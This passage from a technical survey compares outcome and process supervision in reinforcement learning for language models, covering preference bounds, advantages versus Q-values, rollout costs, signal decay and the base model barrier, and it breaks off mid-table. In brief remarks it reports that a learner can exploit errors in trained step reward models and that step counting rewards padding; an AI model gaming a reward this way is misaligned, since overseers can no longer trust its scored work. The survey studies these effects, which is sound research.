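$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\alpha}}\; H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)}{n}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\min_{|w|\le H}\mathrm{sig}'(\gamma w).$$

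They describe this as the same dependence on horizon and coverage as with numerical labels, up to constants of the preference model. But the number of episodes is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, which is about $2e^{\gamma H}/\gamma^2$ when $\gamma H$ is large. For $\gamma = 1$ and $H = 20$, this factor is nearly a billion. If $\gamma$ stays fixed while tasks get longer, the guarantee is exponential in $H$ and so doesn't meet the polynomial standard. If $\gamma$ is $1/H$, then $1/\alpha$ is only about $10H^2$, and the number of episodes is of order $H^6 C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)/\varepsilon^2$.

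In other work, the scale of the rewards makes this factor easy to miss. Chen and colleagues extend their online algorithm to Bradley–Terry comparisons and report the same statistical efficiency as with outcome labels. Their total rewards lie in $[0,1]$, so the totals of two trajectories differ by at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the slope is therefore at least 0.19, and comparisons lose only a modest constant factor of information. If $\gamma$ is much larger on this scale, meaning that the rater distinguishes more sharply between trajectories, the smallest slope again shrinks like $e^{-\gamma}$.

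The exponential factor is probably not always unavoidable. Ren and Xie prove no lower bound for preferences, and their $\alpha$ uses the smallest slope that any pair could have. On the chain with 20 steps, rewards of 0 and 1, and random actions, the total rewards of two trajectories typically differ by about 3. For $\gamma = 1$, the slope averages 0.11 over random pairs, but the smallest possible slope is about $2\times10^{-9}$. Most of the information comes from pairs that are fairly close, which the worst-case constant does not take into account.

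Comparisons can remove the difficulty behind the lower bounds for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose two trajectories have totals of 50 and 49. If a rater judges each separately, both get a "yes" almost every time, so the verdicts contain almost no information about which is better. A rater who compares them picks the better one 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to identify it. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, someone collecting preferences should compare trajectories of similar quality, because the result of comparing an excellent trajectory with a terrible one is nearly certain.

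## Step checks, values and advantages

Process supervision provides a label for every step, whereas the labels discussed so far apply to whole trajectories or segments of them. The term can refer to step rewards or correctness labels, which the first section distinguished, or to values or advantages. A result about one of these four quantities may not hold for another.

### Four labels for one solution

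Suppose Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each and two books at 5 dollars each, and pays with 30 dollars. Her change is 8 dollars. A language model writes the four steps below, adds 12 and 10 wrongly, and answers 6. The checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no other reward.

| Step | Step reward | Correct so far? | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
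| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. | 0 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 2. The books cost 2 × 5 = 10. | 0 | Yes | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 3. Together they cost 12 + 10 = 24. | 0 | No | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 4. The change is 30 − 24 = 6. | 0 | No | 0 | −0.1 |

The fourth column gives an illustrative chance, for each step, that a solver $\mu$ reaches the right answer if it takes over after that step and finishes the solution by itself. Before step 1, the chance is 70%.

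All step rewards are 0 because only a right final answer earns anything. The verdict on the work so far turns to "no" at step 3 and stays there, although the subtraction in step 4 is right. The chance of success after a step is that step's Q-value, $Q_h^\mu(s_h,a_h)$. It doesn't fall to 0 at step 3, because the solver might notice the mistake and correct it. The advantage is the change in this chance due to the step:

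$$A_h^\mu(s,a) = Q_h^\mu(s,a) - V_h^\mu(s).$$

A step's correctness depends only on the text, but its Q-value and advantage also depend on which solver finishes the solution, since a better solver would be more likely to repair step 3.

In practice, human labels mix correctness with usefulness. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, which could be a false statement or a step that one would have to undo to reach the answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used three labels: roughly, positive for a correct step that makes progress, neutral for a correct step that doesn't, and negative for everything else.

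### Advantages as rewards

The advantages in the table add up to −0.7, which is the outcome, 0, minus the solver's initial chance of 0.7. This holds for every policy on average, and the general statement is known as the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A_h^\mu(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

To prove it, let $\pi$ produce a trajectory and add up the terms

$$r_h^\star(s_h,a_h) + V_{h+1}^\mu(s_{h+1}) - V_h^\mu(s_h).$$

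The intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V_1^\mu(s_1) = J(\mu)$. Given $s_h$ and $a_h$, each term averages to $A_h^\mu(s_h,a_h)$, so averaging over trajectories gives the lemma.

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest total reward. A learner can therefore use the advantages of any policy, even a bad one, as step rewards.

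Theorem 6 of Jia and colleagues allows for errors. Suppose the learner has an estimate $\hat r$ of $A^\mu$ whose average squared error is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2$ on some distribution $\nu$ of state-action pairs, and finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose total under $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}$ of the best. Then

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\nu)}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}.$$

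Here $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\nu)$ measures how well $\nu$ covers every possible policy. (The paper prints the condition on $\hat r$ without the square, but the proof requires it.) With 10 steps and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\nu) = 100$, keeping the first term below 0.1 requires very accurate advantages, with a typical error of at most 0.0005. For text, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\nu)$ can also be exponential in the length, as discussed in the section on coverage.

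### Adding up Q-values counts rewards twice

Jia and colleagues also show that Q-values can fail as step rewards. In their two-step example, action 0 at step 1 leads to state $b$ and action 1 leads to state $c$, with no reward for either. In $b$, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0. In $c$, action 0 gives 2/3 and action 1 gives 1/2. The policy $\mu$ takes action 0 at step 1 and would take action 1 in either state at step 2, so it earns nothing.

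| Route | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To $b$, then action 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To $b$, then action 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| To $c$, then action 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| To $c$, then action 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to $c$ and loses 1/3. The Q-value at step 1 already includes the 1/2 that $\mu$ would receive in $c$, and the Q-value at step 2 counts that reward again. In general, the sum of Q-values equals the sum of advantages plus $\sum_h V_h^\mu(s_h)$, which is a bonus for passing through states where $\mu$ has high value.

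If solutions can vary in length, this bonus rewards stalling. For example, when the solver's chance of success is 0.9, writing ten true sentences that make no progress adds 9 to the sum of Q-values but nothing to the sum of advantages.

Q-values still work for comparing actions in the same state, because they differ from the advantages there only by the constant $V_h^\mu(s)$. For the same reason, advantages are no better than Q-values for a learner that takes the highest-scoring action at every step. In the example, such a learner would also go to $c$ using advantages, since 1/2 is more than 0. Theorem 6 is about learners that maximise the total over the whole trajectory, which takes planning.

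Correctness labels cause similar trouble when a learner adds them up. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that a 100-step argument with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average, but only a 37% chance of being correct throughout. Counting correct steps also rewards padding. Early in Lightman and colleagues' data collection, people extended solutions step by step from options they had judged positive or neutral, and often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that did not advance the solution. Lightman and colleagues score a complete solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct.

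### Rollouts

A learner can estimate Q-values and advantages without human step labels. It stops a solution after some step, uses $\mu$ to finish it $W$ times, and records how often the final answer is right across these continuations, called rollouts. Their success rate is an unbiased estimate of the chance of success from that point, and the rate after a step minus the rate before it estimates the step's advantage. Rollouts are especially useful for text, where ordinary data contain only one outcome for almost every state.

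The method assumes that the learner can return to the same state any number of times, which is called resetting. A language model can do this by rereading the same partial text. But *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots can't reset at will, so methods based on many rollouts from each state don't carry over to them. A doctor can't return a patient to last week's condition either. A program that edits files and sends emails can be reset only partly, since one can restore the files but not recall the emails.

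Rollouts also cost a lot. The estimated success rate has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt W)$. If the chances of success in two states differ by $\Delta$, making this difference twice its standard error takes up to

$$W = \frac{2}{\Delta^2}$$

rollouts from each state. In Ana's problem, a handful of rollouts would expose step 3, which lowers the chance by 0.8. The gain of 0.1 from step 1 could take 200 rollouts from each side, and a gain of 0.01 could take 20,000. Checking all steps of a ten-step solution with 200 rollouts per step means 2,000 completions, each with its own outcome check.

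When success is rare, the main problem is seeing any success. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ rollouts on average, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about $3/p$. For $p = 0.001$, these are 1,000 and 3,000 rollouts. Distinguishing a state with success probability $p$ from one with $2p$ takes about $12/p$ rollouts from each, or 12,000. This is far fewer than the 2 million that the formula $2/\Delta^2$ gives for $\Delta = p$, because the outcome has a small variance when success is rare.

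On the 20-step chain where every step must succeed, a solver that acts at random succeeds only about once in 500,000 rollouts even after a correct first action. After 18 correct actions, its chance is 1/4. A learner that already has one correct solution can therefore reset to states near the end of that solution and work backwards with few rollouts. Without a correct solution, resetting doesn't help much because the learner doesn't know which states are worth returning to.

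Emadi argues that correlation limits rollouts further. If the outcomes of any two rollouts have correlation $\rho$, then $W$ of them are worth only

$$\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, so that 16 rollouts were worth about two. But this limit shouldn't apply to estimating the chance of success in one particular state. If the model samples every continuation independently from the same text, the outcomes are independent given that text. The measured correlation probably reflects differences between problems, since two attempts at an easy problem both tend to succeed. It limits how much one can learn about the average problem from many rollouts on a few problems.

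### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 GSM8K problems and tested it on another 1,319. For outcome feedback, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and trained on those with the right final answer. For process feedback, it imitated solutions written by people.

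They also trained two reward models, which score solutions. One learned from outcomes and predicted after every step whether the final answer would be right, so it estimates the chance of success. The other learned from 9,856 human labels of whether the steps so far were correct. At test time, the system wrote 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
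|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model as the reward | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Outcome feedback led to nearly as many right answers as process feedback, with one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. It did worse on the reasoning behind right answers, although those figures are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and rises to 31.7% if only one did.

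The outcome reward model agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer. In arithmetic, the chance of success also usually falls sharply at the first mistake, as it does for Ana, so the two kinds of label nearly coincide. Some disagreement with the outcomes is unavoidable because nobody can know at step 2 whether a slip will follow at step 5. Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may not extend to domains where a bad step can help produce a good outcome.

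Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels, using GPT-4, the harder MATH benchmark and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They tested each reward model only by how often the solution it scored highest, out of many, had the right answer, and didn't train the solver with reinforcement learning. The step reward model's top solution was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

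These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step reward model in place of human labellers to judge up to 200 solutions per problem. They then trained small reward models on the same solutions, using either the large model's step labels, its single verdict on each solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the contrast with Uesato and colleagues' results to scale. They say that a few step labels perform about as well as many outcome labels, but that step labels do better when there are many of both.

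### Does the gap come from the algorithms?

Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in experiments probably comes from the algorithms, not from a statistical disadvantage of outcomes. Their theorem supports this only when process supervision means step rewards that add up to the outcome. Lightman and colleagues use labels that mark whether each step is correct, which contain information that outcomes lack.

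Lightman and colleagues deliberately limited this extra information by labelling each solution only up to its first mistake. Step and outcome labels then give the same information about a correct solution, but for a wrong one the step labels also show where the first mistake is. That location can still add a lot of information. If 95% of ten-step solutions to a hard problem are wrong, an outcome label supplies 0.29 bits on average, while the location of the first mistake can supply up to 3.3 bits for each wrong solution.

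A large gap between outcome labels and step labels is also possible in theory. If a solution counts as correct only when every step is correct, the outcome follows the all-success rule from the previous section, where learning can require on the order of $2^H$ episodes with outcome labels but only one with step labels. Even the best possible algorithm might therefore do better with step labels, so the controlled comparison isn't evidence that the algorithms are weak.

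Other results do suggest that learners could make better use of outcomes. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, training against the outcome reward model instead of the final answers reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 13.8% and faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, without using any human step labels.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to reason about a solution and then judge each step and the outcome. The reward depends only on whether the model judges the outcome correctly. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. It beat every trained step checker in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus with only a prompt, but scored below o1-mini. Training a good step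 checker therefore doesn't require human step labels. However, the training probably drew on knowledge the model already had, since 3,200 outcomes would hardly be enough to teach it mathematics from scratch.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares step and outcome rewards by training a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO. The step reward was the share of calculations that matched a reference solution, and the outcome reward was 1 for a right final answer. Test accuracy was higher with step rewards (63.7%) than with outcome rewards (53.8%). Mixtures with 90%, 50% and 10% weight on the step reward reached 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%.

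The reference solutions contain intermediate results that a final answer doesn't, so the two learners again had different information. Palandye and colleagues report only one accuracy per setting, so we can't tell how much the results vary between training runs. The 10% mixture did worse than outcome rewards alone. They suspect that the two rewards conflict, but chance could also explain the difference. In their check of 45 questions, 22% of the step-reward model's solutions were valid, compared with 40% for outcome rewards, which doesn't support their conclusion that step rewards make the reasoning more valid. The step-reward model also wrote longer solutions, and more of them contained contradictions.

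In larger projects, the step reward usually comes from a trained model instead of a reference solution. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that these models can be biased or badly calibrated and that a learner can exploit their mistakes, while an outcome reward is reliable if its checker is. The step rewards in the theorems have no such errors.

None of these experiments directly tests the suggestion of Jia and colleagues. A direct test would need a task whose outcome is the sum of its step rewards, such as a game with points, and two learners trained on the same trajectories, one given the points from each step and the other only the final score.

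### How far back a mistake remains visible

Emadi asks how well outcomes can reveal a faulty step early in a long process. Suppose the work is either sound or flawed, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other, through a slip or a repair. The run succeeds if the work is sound at the end. With $k$ steps to go, the chance of success is $0.9^k$ higher for sound work than for flawed work. This difference is 35 percentage points for 10 steps and half a point for 50 steps. By the formula for rollouts, detecting a difference of half a point takes about 75,000 rollouts from each state.

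Emadi's general result, the Signal Decay Bound, measures how different two distributions are by their chi-squared divergence. Let $D_t$ be this divergence immediately after step $t$ between a process with a good step $t$ and one with a bad step $t$. If every later step multiplies the divergence by at most $\eta < 1$, then telling the two apart takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\eta^{H-t} D_t}$$

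outcomes. In the example, $\eta = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. Solving for the number of steps gives the "critical horizon" of the title, about $\log(nD_t)/\log(1/\eta)$. With a million outcomes and $D_t = 0.1$, it is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 steps for $\eta = 0.7$.

The result assumes that the two processes differ only at step $t$, that the policy stays fixed, and that the test uses only the outcomes. It also assumes that the work so far has a summary, roughly its meaning, with the Markov property. Different summaries must often lead to the same next summary, because otherwise $\eta$ would be 1 and the difference between the processes would not fade.

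This last assumption is the most questionable, because Emadi's own definition of outcome supervision lets the learner see whole trajectories. Suppose a learner can tell the two states in the example apart, without knowing which is better, and both are common. From 100 episodes it can estimate, at each step, how much the current state affects the next one. The true effect is 0.9 and the standard error is about 0.04. The learner can tell from the outcomes which final state is successful. It can then work backwards with the Bellman equation to find the better state at every step, even 50 steps before the end, where the bound for outcomes alone is tens of thousands of episodes.

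For text, this requires a short summary of the work, which raises the difficulties described in the section on coverage. A learner without such a summary is close to the situation Emadi describes, but more outcome labels are only one way around the barrier.

Occasional checks are another option. Emadi shows that if every step has the same $\eta$, evenly spaced checks keep the longest unchecked stretch as short as possible. In an example with 50 manufacturing stages, $\eta = 0.85$ and $D_t = 0.2$, tracing a fault to the start takes at least 13,700 final test results at an error level of 10%. With one check halfway, this lower bound falls to about 240. In either case, collecting that many results doesn't guarantee success.

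Emadi's experiments on signal decay are less informative than they look, because they used artificial chains with a known $\eta$, built so that the bound would hold with equality. The measured decay matched the bound exactly. In a test with 1,000 outcomes and $\eta = 0.7$, accuracy fell to chance about 23 steps before the end, close to the predicted 26. The experiments with language models covered wrong answers with mostly correct steps and the correlation between rollouts, but not signal decay.

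A faint signal means that a step makes little difference to the current policy's success, but the step can still be important. On the all-success chain, the right first action hardly changes a random solver's chance of success, but the best policy can't succeed without it. The signal becomes stronger as the solver improves. If the solver makes a fatal mistake with probability $p$ at each step, a mistake with 50 steps to go lowers its chance of success by $(1-p)^{50}$. That is about $10^{-15}$ for $p = 0.5$, but 8 percentage points for $p = 0.05$ and 61 for $p = 0.01$.

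## Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

Pass-or-fail outcomes are useful only once the learner sometimes succeeds, since failures alone don't show which attempts came closest. A language model can usually succeed on some attempts before outcome training, because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. The policy at the start of outcome training is called the base policy, and its success rate limits how much the learner can gain from the outcomes.

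### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the base policy gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Success rate per step | Chance that a full run succeeds | Full runs until the first success | Single steps, if the learner can check and retry each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 194 | 56 |
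| 0.5 | $9\times10^{-16}$ | about $10^{15}$ | 100 |

With only an outcome label, the learner has to get all 50 steps right in the same run, so its chance of success is the product of the success rates of the steps. If it can check each step and retry until the step is right, the expected tries for each step add up to 50 divided by the success rate per step. One of the last two columns counts full runs and the other counts single steps. At a success rate of 0.9 per step, the learner needs on average 194 full runs, or 9,700 steps, without checks and 56 steps with them. When the rate falls to 0.5, the number of tries with checks less than doubles, but the number of full runs without them grows by a factor of almost six trillion.

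Most methods for training language models on outcomes are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters $w$ in the direction that raises the average outcome. In the simplest version, each episode changes them by

$$\eta\, Y\, \nabla \log \pi_w(\tau),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the gradient points towards making the trajectory $\tau$ more likely. If $Y$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a failed episode changes nothing.

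A low initial success rate slows learning. Suppose the policy faces a single problem with success rate $p$ and has one parameter, the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$. The average update changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, and a small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. The success rate therefore grows by an average amount proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$ per update, and raising it from $\alpha$ to $1-\varepsilon$ takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms. This is practical for $\alpha = 1/1{,}000$, but not for $\alpha = 10^{-15}$.

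### One right answer per prompt

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, find the same two terms in a model that is closer to text. An answer to a prompt $x$ consists of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. Exactly one answer, $y^\star(x)$, passes, so a single wrong token means failure. The model has a fixed feature map $\phi$ with vectors of length at most 1, and it learns only the weights $w$:

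$$\pi_w(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \propto \exp\big(\langle w, \phi(x, y_{1:h})\rangle\big).$$

This corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. The main assumption is a margin. For some weight vector $w^\star$ of length 1, the right next token always scores at least $\gamma$ higher than any wrong one, provided that all earlier tokens are right:

$$\langle w^\star, \phi(x, y^\star_{1:h})\rangle \;\ge\; \langle w^\star, \phi(x, y^\star_{1:h-1}, y)\rangle + \gamma \quad\text{for every wrong token } y.$$

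Because only one answer passes, every success reveals the complete right answer. The policy-gradient update is then the same as the update of supervised learning, in which the learner sees the right answer from the start. With a step size that adapts to the gradient, supervised learning needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples to get the average error down to $\varepsilon$. If the learner finds the right answer with probability $\alpha$ per attempt and makes one attempt per prompt, each such example costs $1/\alpha$ attempts, for a total of about

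$$\frac{1}{\alpha\gamma^2\varepsilon}.$$

The learner can do better by making several attempts at the same prompt. In an improved version, it tries its current policy once. If this fails, it draws up to about $1/\alpha$ further answers, half of them from the base policy and half at random, until one passes. The current policy fails on only about $1/\gamma^2$ prompts during the whole of training, so the learner rarely has to pay for these extra attempts. The total number of attempts falls to about

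$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha + \frac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, the first formula gives a million attempts and the second gives 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The Likelihood Quantile

A base policy doesn't have the same success rate on every prompt. Suppose it succeeds half of the time on 90% of prompts, 1% of the time on another 9%, and with probability $10^{-15}$ on the remaining 1%. Its average success rate of 45% gives no hint of the last group. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the Likelihood Quantile of a base policy $q$ as

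$$\mathrm{LQ}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\big\{\alpha : \mathbb{P}_x\big(q(y^\star(x)\mid x) \le \alpha\big) \le \varepsilon\big\}.$$

$\mathrm{LQ}_q(\varepsilon)$ is the success rate that the base policy exceeds on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. In the example, it is 0.5 for $\varepsilon = 20\%$, 0.01 for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $10^{-15}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\mathrm{LQ}_q(\varepsilon)$ in the formulas above gives the number of attempts needed to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$. Outcome training can thus raise the average success rate from 45% to nearly 99% with a moderate number of attempts, but going much further takes on the order of $10^{15}$.

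The algorithms in these upper bounds are variants of policy gradient. The matching lower bounds are more general:

| At least this much | For whom |
|---|---|
| $1/(\mathrm{LQ}_q(\varepsilon)\,\gamma^2)$ attempts and $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts | Every learner with a base policy and outcome labels |
| $1/(\mathrm{LQ}_q(\varepsilon)\,\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ attempts | Every such learner that makes one attempt per prompt |
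| $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, or else $\mathrm{LQ}_q(\varepsilon) \le k^{-H}$ | Every method of pretraining a model of this form |

All three are worst-case statements, so they show that some distribution of prompts is hard, not that a typical one is. The lower bounds on attempts also require a margin $\gamma$ below $1/H$, so their factor of $1/\gamma^2$ is already larger than $H^2$.

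The result in the last row leads to what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the base model barrier. With many more than $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, supervised pretraining alone reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$. With fewer, the base policy may do no better than random guessing on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, and outcome training then needs a number of attempts exponential in $H$. In the worst case, no outcome training algorithm can get the error far below what pretraining could already achieve unless it makes exponentially many attempts.

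They contrast this with Jia and colleagues' finding that learning from outcomes is only polynomially harder than learning from step rewards. The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues' bound also contains a coverage coefficient. For text, this coefficient is the trajectory coverage $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, which equals $1/\alpha$ when only one answer is right and the base policy supplies the data.

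In practice, a learner often samples only from the policy it is training, and the guarantee is then much weaker. If the base policy has an average success rate of 45%, policy gradient makes the right answer nearly certain on about 45% of prompts, after a number of updates proportional to $H/\gamma^4$. This doesn't guarantee a higher average than before, although Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu expect a better analysis to improve the rate.

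Their experiments illustrate the barrier more than they test it. In an artificial task with 128 tokens per answer, the prompts fell into 32 clusters, and the base policy's success rate was below $10^{-12}$ on four of them. Training on outcomes never improved those four. Training used about four million attempts across all 32 clusters, so the chance of any success on those four was less than one in a million. They also compared the open model Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, and both had a Likelihood Quantile of zero once $\varepsilon$ was small enough. But they sampled only 64 answers per problem, and a model with a 1% success rate fails all 64 times about half of the time.

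### Checks after every token

The barrier disappears if the learner can check after each token whether the answer is right so far. (Such a check is a correctness label, not a step reward.) If its current policy gets a prompt wrong, the learner can build the right answer one token at a time, drawing candidates for each position until one passes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that the number of checks is then about

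$$\frac{H \min\big(1/\mathrm{LQ}^{\mathrm{TL}}_q(\varepsilon),\, k\big)}{\gamma^2} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon}.$$

The token-level quantile $\mathrm{LQ}^{\mathrm{TL}}_q$ replaces the probability of the whole answer in $\mathrm{LQ}_q$ with the probability of the least likely right token, given the right tokens before it. Even a random policy finds the right token once in $k$ tries on average, so the number of tries needed grows at most linearly with $H$. In the experiment, where $H = 128$ and $k = 32$, $Hk$ is 4,096, while $k^H$ is about $5\times10^{192}$. Training with these checks improved the four clusters on which outcome training had failed.

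### Few rewards, many samples

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the rewards the learner uses separately from the answers it samples from the model. The results above combine the two counts. Rewards can be scarcer than samples if, for example, a person has to read every proof. The learner maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the base policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Let $\pi_\beta$ be the best policy for this objective.

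If rewards lie in $[0,1]$ and differences between them are linear in $d$ features, an earlier algorithm needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards, whatever the base policy. But the number of samples does depend on the base policy. In high dimensions, any algorithm that uses fewer rewards than a constant fraction of the number of possible answers must draw on the order of $C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi_\beta)$ samples, up to a cap that is exponential in $1/\beta$. The cap exists because a strong penalty keeps $\pi_\beta$ close to the base policy. In the hard example, there is one hidden good answer, and the learner can either keep sampling until it turns up or guess a direction in $d$ dimensions. Both take exponentially long.

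The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both quantities near these limits. It samples many pairs of answers from the base policy, but obtains their rewards only when the difference between their features is unlike earlier differences. Because the features have $d$ dimensions, this can't happen often, so the number of rewards stays small however many pairs the algorithm samples.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, by contrast, find that a learner may need exponentially many outcome labels. The two papers assume different reward functions. When rewards are linear in a few features, the rewards of some answers predict those of others, which isn't generally the case when only one exact answer passes.

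Foster and colleagues also show that a learner can sometimes replace $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ with a token-level coefficient, which can be 2 when $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is $2^H$. This requires only rewards for whole answers, unlike the token checks above. But the learner must be able to return to any partial text, and $\pi_\beta$ must have a linear form after every possible beginning, including wrong ones. An exact-match reward generally violates this linear condition. After a wrong token, no continuation can earn the reward, so $\pi_\beta$ continues like the base policy, whereas after several right tokens it may strongly favor the next right one.

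### How pretraining creates coverage

The standard measure of pretraining error, cross-entropy, can be a poor guide to how well a model will do after outcome training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose the coverage profile instead. For a target policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

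the probability that $\pi$ writes an answer that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write. A simple method called Best-of-$N$ draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that it works well when this probability is small and, in general, only then. If one answer is right and $\pi$ always writes it, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the fraction of prompts on which the model's success rate is at most $1/N$. It then contains the same information as the Likelihood Quantile, read in the other direction.

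Pretraining improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and doesn't occur among 1,000 training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, which makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite, but the model misses only 1 case in 10,000. More generally, for a linear model with $d$ parameters and $n_0$ training examples, Chen, Huang and colleagues show that the uncovered fraction is at most about $d/n_0$ and depends on the length $H$ only through logarithms. By contrast, the divergence can be as large as $H/(4n_0)$ even for a model with a single parameter.

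This result is consistent with the base model barrier, though it sounds more hopeful. Pretraining leaves only a small fraction of cases uncovered, but in those cases the model may be no better than chance. The hopeful result also assumes that the training data contain good answers with reasonable probability.

### When a success doesn't reveal the right steps

In the model of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, an answer with wrong steps can't pass by luck. Without this restriction, a high success rate is no longer enough.

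Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study such a task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The prompt lists the links of two $L$-point chains in arbitrary order and names a starting point. The model writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it passes if that chain contains the starting point. A model that jumps between points at random passes half the time.

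Suppose the model follows the chain at each step with probability 0.8 and otherwise jumps to a random point, after which it is about equally likely to reach either end. From three steps before the end, it follows the chain all the way with probability $0.8^3 = 51\%$, so it passes about 76% of the time. From 50 steps before the end, it passes 50.0007% of the time. Outcome rewards therefore favor following the chain on short problems, but on long ones the benefit is too small to detect.

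Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that what a one-layer transformer learns depends on how far from the end its training problems start. If a fixed fraction $c$ of the problems start within a constant distance of the end, and all others are sufficiently hard, the model learns to follow the chain with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ per step, in a time of order $L^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$. This skill generalizes to every starting point. If all training problems start at a distance proportional to $L$, the policy stays almost unchanged for a time exponential in $L$. The proof uses exact average gradients and a model that already prefers forward steps to backward ones, so neither sampling noise nor a complete lack of skill explains the failure.

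They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. All tests used problems of complexity 15.

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy on complexity 15 |
|---|---|
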